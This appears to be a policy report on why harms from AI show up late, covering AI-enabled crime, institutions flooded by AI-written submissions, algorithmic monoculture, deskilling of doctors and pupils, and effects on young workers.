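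Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It first appeared in 1989, when thousands of people received in the post a floppy disk that supposedly contained information about AIDS. The program on it locked them out of their files and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post office box in Panama, but few people paid.

Criminals tried ransomware again in the mid-2000s with better encryption, but it became a mass business only after September 2013, when a program called CryptoLocker began demanding payment by bitcoin or other methods. By one estimate, its victims paid more than $27 million in two months. Developers soon began renting ransomware to less skilled criminals for a share of the proceeds. In 2023, victims worldwide paid more than $1 billion, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. The National Crime Agency's *SOC Online* (2026) still ranks ransomware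 as the most harmful organised cybercrime in the UK. It cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion.

A regulator reviewing ten years of evidence in 1999 would reasonably have concluded that ransomware had failed. Criminals already had the basic idea, but they lacked an easy way to reach many victims and an easy way to collect payment anonymously. They now have both, so AI crime is unlikely to take the 24 years that ransomware took.

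Criminals have been quicker to use AI for impersonation. Public tools for swapping faces in videos appeared around the start of 2018. The following year, fraudsters reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice and took €220,000 from a British energy company. In February 2024, criminals used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of a finance worker's colleagues in an online meeting to persuade the worker to transfer £20 million, according to the National Assessment Centre (2026), which writes intelligence assessments for the UK's National Crime Agency.

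Official loss figures took even longer to appear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* dates the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 to 6 April 2026. That FBI report was the first in its series to count losses linked to AI, about eight years after the first face-swapping tools. A fraud committed in January 2025 therefore entered the published total about 15 months later.

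PPC Land reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported lost to all internet crime, and slightly less than the $929 million that the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists for romance and similar confidence frauds. The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because AI makes fraud more lucrative, or because criminals use it mainly in investment scams, where losses are large even without AI. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total.

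The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A victim who doesn't realise a voice was cloned has no reason to mention AI. But some victims may blame AI for a deception that didn't use it.

### What official assessments have concluded

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Europol, the EU's police agency, said in March 2025 that AI was accelerating organised crime. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), published the same month by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found that criminals' use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating. The newest broad assessment is the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026).

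| Date | Source | Conclusion about crime |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | National Cyber Security Centre | AI will make cyberattacks more numerous and harmful |
| March 2025 | Europol | AI is accelerating organised crime |
| March 2025 | Burton | Use is at an early stage, with substantial acceleration |
| March 2026 | National Assessment Centre | AI improves existing frauds but has not created entirely new ones |
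| April 2026 | FBI | Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million in losses |
| 2026 | National Crime Agency | Technology is no longer just an enabler and is driving a large-scale transformation |

The wording has become stronger, from a forecast in 2024 to a claim in 2026 that a transformation is in progress. But the National Crime Agency's conclusion covers social media, drones and satellite internet as well as AI. Its ratings are also less dramatic. It judged that the threat from cybercrime did not change in 2024 or 2025, and that the threat from fraud rose in 2024 and then held steady. The harm from both increased in 2025, but the agency attributes the rise in cybercrime harm to a small number of very damaging attacks.

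AI's part in those attacks is unclear. The agency reports that criminals from English-speaking countries have carried out attacks in which their fluent English helped them deceive employees. These criminals would have gained little from AI translation. The agency sees only "incremental improvements" in malicious software written by AI.

Criminals took up AI much faster to make images of child sexual abuse. The National Crime Agency finds criminal use of AI most visible in this area and in fraud. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. An offender who makes these videos for himself need not deceive anyone, buy a service from a specialist or launder money. Regulators should be less reassured by a first year with little reported misuse when a crime involves fewer stages.

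### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A theft this large is a natural place to look for criminals' use of AI, but Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was Binance's own AI.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarises Binance's account of the theft. The operation began in June and involved a fake job interview for a Binance engineer. On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal regards every other step as classic, saying "None of it required a model."

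Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. Even if his claim is right, the attackers may have used AI where they didn't need it. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe the country's hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also says AI is helping attackers. AI may have made months of preparation easier, but neither report shows that it made this theft possible. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such crimes soon, which implies that most of its effect is still to come.

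If Segal is right, a regulator who monitored only criminals' use of AI would have missed what was new about the theft. When a company gives an AI tool broad access to its systems, thieves can exploit the tool with skills they already have, without spending years learning to use AI themselves. Ben Collier, a co-author of the study by Hughes and colleagues, had warned of this months earlier. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, he told industry "don't panic yet" about criminals' own use of AI, and said the immediate danger came from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems.

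Segal also gives a reason such attacks may take longer to come to light. An employee who realises that a job interview was a trap cannot report it without admitting to looking for another job. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

### Why some feared uses may never spread

A long delay before harm appears can also mean that the harm will never come. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found that AI had done little to disrupt cybercrime up to January 2026. It had mainly helped people who already ran automated schemes, such as junk websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Beginners got little from AI coding assistants because they could already find ready-made programs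 that worked.

Laboratory demonstrations can be a poor guide to what criminals will do. The researchers cite Rowhammer, a complex attack on computer memory that specialists have shown to be possible but criminals hardly use. An experienced team can spend months getting an attack to work once, whereas a criminal business needs a method that works cheaply and repeatedly.

Sellers of criminal AI have also struggled to persuade customers. Dupont and colleagues studied 163 forum conversations from the first seven months of 2025 and concluded that criminal use was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". The participants discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Many products were of little value or were scams aimed at other criminals. Experienced offenders worried that AI companies were monitoring their conversations and helping the police.

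Defenders learn too. Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024 as more victims refused to pay. Some romance scammers complain that people have become warier of automated messages. But criminals adapt in turn. The National Assessment Centre describes how fraudsters started tricking customers into revealing one-time passcodes when banks began to protect accounts with them.

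The sceptical case is strongest for technical hacking by ordinary offenders and weaker for fraud. Hughes and colleagues say their data reveal little directly about AI fraud against companies, which more professional groups seem to commit. The National Assessment Centre, which has access to police intelligence, thinks it highly likely that language models are contributing to significant growth in phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information.

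Evidence from 2026 also suggests that delays are getting shorter. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. The forum members mostly used it for ordinary software work, and many failed to make money from what they built. The method behind the 2025 espionage campaign took less than a year to reach every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. Some criminals took 18 months after ChatGPT, but a regulator who expects the same delay with the next model may be too optimistic.

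### Telling delay from absence

Crime counts can't show whether criminals are slow to adopt a technique or will never adopt it, but regulators can look for signs that it is moving from one stage to the next. One sign is who discusses AI on the forum Dread. If it is still mainly hackers, AI may be only a curiosity. A steady rise in discussion among people who rob banks or launder money would suggest that the technique is becoming useful in practice, and it could come before a rise in reported losses.

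A trade in help and training is another sign that criminals find a tool useful. When earlier criminal tools became useful, people began to sell guides, set-up services and customer support. Hughes and colleagues looked for a similar trade in AI agents that could run the routine parts of a cybercrime business and found none. Its absence more than three years after ChatGPT's release is better evidence than a lack of news stories, because sellers would have had a reason to advertise. It is weaker evidence about agents, since capable ones are much newer than ChatGPT.

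Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well some safeguards work by tracking what people charge to make sexual images of others without their consent. If safeguards make the images hard to produce, customers have to pay someone who knows how to get round the safeguards. A falling price may mean that this skill has become common, but it may also mean that demand has collapsed, so regulators also need to know the number of sales and whether buyers come back.

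It also helps if analysts name in advance the obstacle that is holding back a crime. In 2005, an analyst could have named the lack of anonymous payment as the main obstacle to ransomware and watched for a solution. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and the CryptoLocker ransomware in 2013. Similarly, if analysts think unreliable voice cloning is holding back a type of fraud, they can check again once cloning works well. If the fraud still hasn't spread a few years later, they have a much better reason to think it never will.

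All of this depends on finding criminals who discuss their use of AI. Dupont and colleagues recommend monitoring forums live as an early warning system, but acknowledge that skilled offenders may keep their best methods to themselves and that some contributors are undercover analysts. The police can add evidence from arrests, especially on whether people without technical skills have begun to commit crimes that used to require them.

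Victims' complaints provide evidence that doesn't depend on what criminals choose to discuss. The FBI has published only one year of AI figures, so they can't yet show a trend. Its next annual report will add a second year, but the number of AI-related complaints can rise just because detection improves, as can a developer's count of bans. Investigators could allow for this by checking a random sample of all complaints each year for signs of AI, whether or not the victim mentioned it.

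## Harms that appear only when adoption is high

Some harms from AI have no culprit, unlike fraud, which investigators can sometimes trace to a criminal who used AI. A person who uses a chatbot to write a court filing does nothing wrong and may benefit a good deal. But if tens of thousands of people do the same, judges may have less time for every case, including those of people who have never used AI. These harms depend on the adoption level, the share of people or organisations in a setting that use AI for a given purpose, so researchers who study users one at a time can miss them.

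### Why a small trial underestimates a queue

Suppose applications reach an office at random intervals and one clerk handles them. The office's load is the share of the clerk's time that the applications take up. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to 1/(1 − load). At a load of 80%, the wait is 1/0.2, or 5, times as long as the clerk needs for one application.

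AI makes applying easier, so people who use it apply more often. If everyone used it, the load would rise to 95%.

| Applicants using AI | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5 units |
| 5% | 80.75% | 5.19 units |
| 50% | 87.5% | 8 units |
| All | 95% | 20 units |

A trial at 5% adoption adds only 0.19 units to the wait. If analysts assume that twenty times as many users will have twenty times the effect, they will predict a wait of about 9 units at full adoption, less than half the true figure. Most of the increase comes from the last few points of load, because a clerk who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

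If the analysts instead compared applicants who use AI with applicants who don't, as researchers usually do, they would find no effect, because everyone stands in the same queue and both groups wait 5.19 units. Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that what one person does changes the outcome for others. Comparing users with non-users measures AI's effect only if the users don't affect the non-users. A bigger trial at the same adoption level would help to find rare harms, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

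### Institutions flooded with cheap submissions

US federal courts are a well-documented example. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about twenty years, roughly 11% of cases involved someone representing themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year the share reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was essentially no rise in patent cases, which need sustained expertise. In a random sample of complaints, the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

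Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts doubts that this proves AI was the cause. He points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt has also risen, and that self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent growth is far larger and faster. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, finds a similar rise even after adjusting for earlier trends. But nobody can settle the question by comparing courts with and without AI, because the whole country got access at once.

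The extra cases create more work for courts. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Yet courts took no longer to resolve these cases, contrary to what the simple queue model would predict. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each filing less attention. Easier access to court also benefits people who have a good claim but can't afford a lawyer, so a regulator can't treat the whole increase in cases as harm.

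At academic journals, the extra work falls mainly on volunteers. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and that papers with AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected 69.6% of the papers whose abstracts had the most AI writing without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of those with little or none. This screening kept many of the papers from reaching reviewers, but someone still had to read them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cautions that the study is observational, covers only one journal and relies on a commercial AI detector.

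Large publishers report similar pressure. According to *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions in 2025 rose by about 20% at Elsevier and more than 30% at Springer Nature. The paper also cites data from a major submission system where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over that period, so reviewers took on about as many papers as before, or slightly more. Demand for reviews grew faster than supply, and some of the growth in demand came before ChatGPT.

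Overload can also lead to more overload. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes a loop in which overburdened reviewers make less accurate decisions, researchers with weak papers see a better chance of acceptance, and their submissions add to the burden.

Recruiters used to be able to treat a carefully tailored job application as a sign that the applicant was able and interested. Achim cites work by Galdin and Silbert, who found that AI weakened this signal and made it harder for employers to identify stronger workers. The first applicant to use AI gains an advantage, but once everyone uses it, employers learn very little from a good letter, and the strongest candidates lose most. A researcher who studied only early users would therefore get a misleadingly positive picture.

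The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that in June 2025 told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that received any comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

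Among the changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. But the delay across all changes came back down because more of them skipped careful human review. A manager who watched only the overall delay would have thought the backlog had cleared. Regulators who monitor courts or benefit offices could make the same mistake unless they also measure how closely officials examine each case.

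He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it.

### Many decisions resting on one model

Suppose five employers each mistakenly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. The employers then switch to the same AI model, which makes half as many mistakes. A study of any one employer would find a clear improvement. But all five now make the same mistakes, so one good applicant in ten can't get a job with any of them. Human recruiters share prejudices and read the same CVs, so the real increase in applicants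 rejected by all five would be smaller, but a study of one employer could not detect it at any size.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the quality of decisions even if the algorithm never breaks down. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own recruiters. Even when each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, the two together can end up with weaker hires than if both had relied on recruiters. When both use the same ranking, the firm that chooses second gets no independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

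*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in a hiring market where firms act on advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in markets of that type. But a small total loss can include a large loss for one person. If every firm rejects one applicant and a nearly equal one gets the job, employers lose little, while the rejected applicant may stay unemployed for years. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization.

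These arguments are largely mathematical, so a regulator would want to know how often real employers make mistakes about the same applicants. An auditor could find out fairly easily by sending the same set of test applications to many employers and counting the strong ones that every employer rejects.

Shared dependence can also cause sudden failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Passengers can switch airlines when one airline's computers fail, but switching doesn't help if several fail together. Customers who depend on the same AI model face the same risk. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost it at once.

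### Loss of variety

A tool can improve each person's work and still make the work as a whole less varied. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this with short stories. Some writers worked alone, and others could get ideas from a language model. In the final data, 600 readers who had not written any of the stories gave 3,519 ratings of 293 stories.

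Readers rated stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable when the writers had access to AI ideas, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories also resembled one another more than stories written without AI ideas did. Each reader rated at most six stories, so no reader could have noticed this. The researchers found the similarity by comparing whole collections.

University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* warns that higher ratings give writers an incentive to use AI more, which could make stories less novel collectively. It is uncertain how far this would go outside the experiment, because the writers produced very short pieces, and people who choose their own models and instructions might get more varied ideas.

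There are signs of something similar in real work. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-generated reviews of journal submissions covered a narrower range of topics than human reviews, with more emphasis on theory and less on data. An author may find one such review useful, but if all of a paper's reviewers rely on AI, they may all overlook the same flaw in the data.

A small trial can reveal a loss of variety, unlike a queue, if researchers measure the collection as well as the individual pieces. It can't show how readers or scientists would fare once most new work was alike, because during the trial they still have plenty of other work to turn to.

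### Trust in genuine recordings

Fake recordings can harm people who never see one. Suppose 100 genuine recordings and one fake of politicians misbehaving appear each year, and viewers can't tell them apart. A viewer should be about 99% confident that any given recording is genuine. If AI raises the number of fakes to 100 and the number of genuine recordings stays the same, that confidence should fall to 50%. A dishonest politician can then dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend".

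Scaling up from low adoption is misleading here too, but this time it overestimates the harm. With five fakes, confidence is about 95%, roughly 4 percentage points lower than with one. If each further fake also lowered confidence by about one percentage point, confidence would reach zero at about 100 fakes, but it is actually 50%. Regulators therefore can't correct the results of small trials just by assuming that they always underestimate harm.

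Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found part of the effect in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, which tested what happens when a politician falsely calls a true story misinformation. Politicians who did this regained some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but mostly did not when it was shown on video. The surveys took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so the result for video may no longer hold.

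Developers' usage records don't show whether a jury disbelieved a genuine recording. Regulators could learn more from repeated surveys that show people real and fake clips and track how often they reject the real ones.

### Trials that vary the adoption level

Researchers can deal with interference by randomising whole groups of people who affect one another. For example, they might draw lots so that 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible people in each town get a tool. They can then measure how much users affect everyone else by comparing non-users in high-adoption towns with people in towns where nobody has the tool.

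Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 235 local areas in France to five levels of coverage, which set the share of young graduates offered help finding work. After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But their gains came partly at the expense of graduates in the same areas who had received no offer, and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit. In an ordinary trial within one town, the displaced graduates would have been the comparison group, and the programme would have looked like a success.

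The same design would suit AI tools for job applications, schoolwork or code. A school system could vary the share of pupils who have an AI tutor, and a large firm could vary the share of developers in each division who have a coding agent.

It is expensive, because people in the same town resemble one another and share the same employers and courts. Statisticians estimate how many independent people a trial is worth with the formula

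effective sample = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of participants, *m* is the number in each town and *ρ* measures how alike people in the same town are, from 0 to 1. With 10,000 people in 20 towns and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the trial provides about as much information as 385 unconnected people. Adding towns helps much more than adding people to the same towns.

Such trials also face practical obstacles. Some towns must reach high adoption, which exposes their residents to the harm under study. In the queue example, a trial that stopped at 50% adoption would have found a wait of 8 units and little sign that it would reach 20 at higher adoption. Harms can also spread between towns, since a journal receives papers from everywhere and a fake video can reach the whole country. Once a chatbot is on general release, researchers can't keep it out of the comparison towns. The best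 time for such a trial is therefore before general release, but developers seldom delay release for a year-long study.

Simulation costs less and can model any level of adoption. *Science Utopia?* (2026) uses language models to simulate a community of researchers who write, submit and review papers. When the simulated community grew and authors could resubmit rejected papers, resubmissions made up 61% of all submissions by the tenth year. Adding researchers did not by itself increase the work per reviewer, because the newcomers also reviewed. This suggests a journal might relieve its reviewers more by limiting resubmissions than by discouraging new authors. But how well the result applies to real journals depends on how closely the simulated researchers behave like real ones, and nobody can check that for a level of adoption that hasn't occurred yet.

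A small trial combined with a simple model can help predict harms that appear only at high adoption. In the queue example, the trial at 5% adoption could have accurately measured the increase in applications from AI users, about 19%. If analysts had also known that the office was already at 80% of capacity, they could have calculated a load of 95% and a wait of 20 units. Their mistake was to scale up the wait instead of the extra applications that caused it. Regulators could therefore start by asking courts, benefit offices and hospitals how close they are to capacity, which requires no AI data.

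### How institutions adapt

All of these forecasts are based on institutions working as they did before, but institutions usually change how they work. If the office in the example increased its capacity by 10%, its load at full adoption would fall from 95% to about 86% and the wait from 20 units to about 7. Institutions can also charge fees, limit submissions or use AI themselves. A forecast that leaves out such responses will exaggerate the harm.

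Curl is a free program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. In 2025, people hoping for cash rewards flooded the project with worthless AI-written reports of security flaws. Its volunteers and staff have adapted several times. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried first. He asked people submitting reports to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

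The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk reports had stopped, and about 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the junk reports surged. Ending the rewards probably helped, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it is hard to say how much the new policy contributed.

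Meanwhile, the number of reports had doubled again. Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones, because someone has to fix the flaw. Stenberg wrote in October that all the key maintainers felt overloaded (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). On 26 October the curl project began handling minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help. More than 90% of recent reports were rated below "high" severity, so this change covers most of the work. The project was receiving about ten reports a day and had limited each contributor to two open pull requests, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

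The curl maintainers did adapt, and users got safer software because people reported real flaws. But each measure dealt with the problem of a few months earlier, and the maintainers lost evenings and weekends because of the delay. Handling reports in public also gives attackers early notice of minor flaws.

Using AI to review AI-assisted work is the most obvious response, but its benefits are uncertain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. The most overloaded teams may be the quickest to adopt it, which would hide some of its benefit.

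Other institutions have limited submissions. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, noticed some scientists submitting large numbers of applications, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, according to Ohio State University's guidance to staff. A funder can do this because nobody has a right to apply for a seventh grant. Federal courts can't refuse cases in large numbers, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships, so courts are far less able to adapt than curl or a funding agency.

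## Harms that build up slowly

Courts can fill up within weeks if enough people start filing cases at once. Other harms depend on how long people use AI rather than how many people use it. A doctor who works with AI for years may get worse at working without it, even if nobody else in the country uses the tool. Researchers can find that kind of harm by studying a modest number of people for long enough. Some harms require both wide adoption and time. If firms widely adopt AI and hire fewer beginners as a result, those beginners have nowhere else to apply, but the shortage of experienced staff comes ten or fifteen years later.

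### Where the time goes

Evidence about slow harms comes late because the effects take time to build up, the outcomes enter the records late, and a model can go out of use before a careful study of it is finished.

Slowly accumulating harms are hard to detect early partly because small effects require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a trial with two equal groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's results differ). Suppose that relying on AI lowers a skill by 0.02 standard deviations a year. Researchers would need 40,000 people per group to detect the loss after one year, but only 1,600 after five years, when it has grown to 0.1. A huge trial could detect the harm in its first year, but the first-year results couldn't show whether the skill would keep falling or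 level off.

Late records delay evidence of harm even when the damage happens at once. Colorectal cancer usually takes many years to grow from an adenoma, a growth that doctors look for in a colonoscopy. If a doctor misses an adenoma in 2026, a cancer registry may not record the resulting cancer until the mid-2030s. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the gap between a decision and its known outcome the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine.

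Meanwhile, developers replace the model. A study of the old model may still be useful, depending on where the harm comes from. If doctors look less carefully because they expect help, a better model won't fix that and may make it worse. But if pupils learn falsehoods because the model's answers contain them, most of the problem may already be gone in the next model.

### Doctors who got used to help

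The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors judge their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen raise this rate in trials. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used such a tool performed when it was off.

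A study covered four Polish clinics that installed an AI tool for colonoscopies in late 2021. Whether the tool was on depended on the date of the examination, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before installation, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

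The clinics also changed in other ways. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. The patients were also slightly younger, although the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The fall was largest at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been partly due to luck.

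*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, found no such decline. It followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who had been best at the start improved. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. The hospital didn't assign patients at random, but the study covered three years rather than the Polish study's three months, so I don't consider the Polish result settled.

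Neither study covers doctors who always have AI, because both groups kept practising without it. A hospital that uses the tool for every patient also stops producing the unassisted results that would reveal a decline.

A decline in skill can make the tool look better than it is. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials arose because doctors did worse than usual when working without AI.

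The paper appeared in August 2025, about 44 months after the clinics installed the tool. The apparent decline took at most three of those months, and collecting, analysing and publishing the data took the rest.

### Pupils and students

Schools should yield evidence sooner, since pupils sit tests within months. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils practising mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and had four 90-minute sessions. One group had a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, another had a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

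Practice grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the protective one. After the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the protective one largely avoided this loss. The results came out in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind both chatbots. By then OpenAI had already made GPT-4o its main model, and it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT before a journal published the paper in mid-2025.

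The results of trials reported in 2026 conflict. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons, and pupils worked with it in pairs. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, though the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already strong gained the most. An outside firm set the tests, and the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils who took the final test.

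*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Pupils in some grades practised mathematics on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what would be expected from earlier research for Khan Academy without AI. Most pupils hardly used the tutor. The typical pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

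*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland, reports a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate is less certain statistically. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which came out a month later, reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised exams on paper.

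One explanation is that the effect depends on what AI replaces. Teachers in Sierra Leone and instructors at the 19 universities built it into their teaching, whereas the Maryland students seem to have used it in place of other parts of the course. This is only a plausible guess, because the trials also differ in age group, subject and type of test. Bastani and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they varied the chatbot's design within a single school.

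None of these trials lasted long enough to show how eight years of doing homework with AI affects a child. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students who had used AI to study a new topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. The students still scored higher when tested again without AI, but that test came only a week later.

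Researchers who try to keep up with the products face a trade-off between realism and certainty. Google replaced the Gemini model six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and the team let classes use the new one, as any school would. That makes the result realistic, but nobody can say which model produced the gain. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a benefit of 0.33 standard deviations from short trials of a science tutor. However, 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test missed the second, and more of them were in the group without AI, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

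### Young workers

Two studies of employment from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examined the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

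Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which could explain part of the fall. The researchers compared workers within the same firm to allow for this, and the pattern remained. But a firm in trouble may stop hiring juniors before it dismisses anyone senior, with or without AI.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than 1%.

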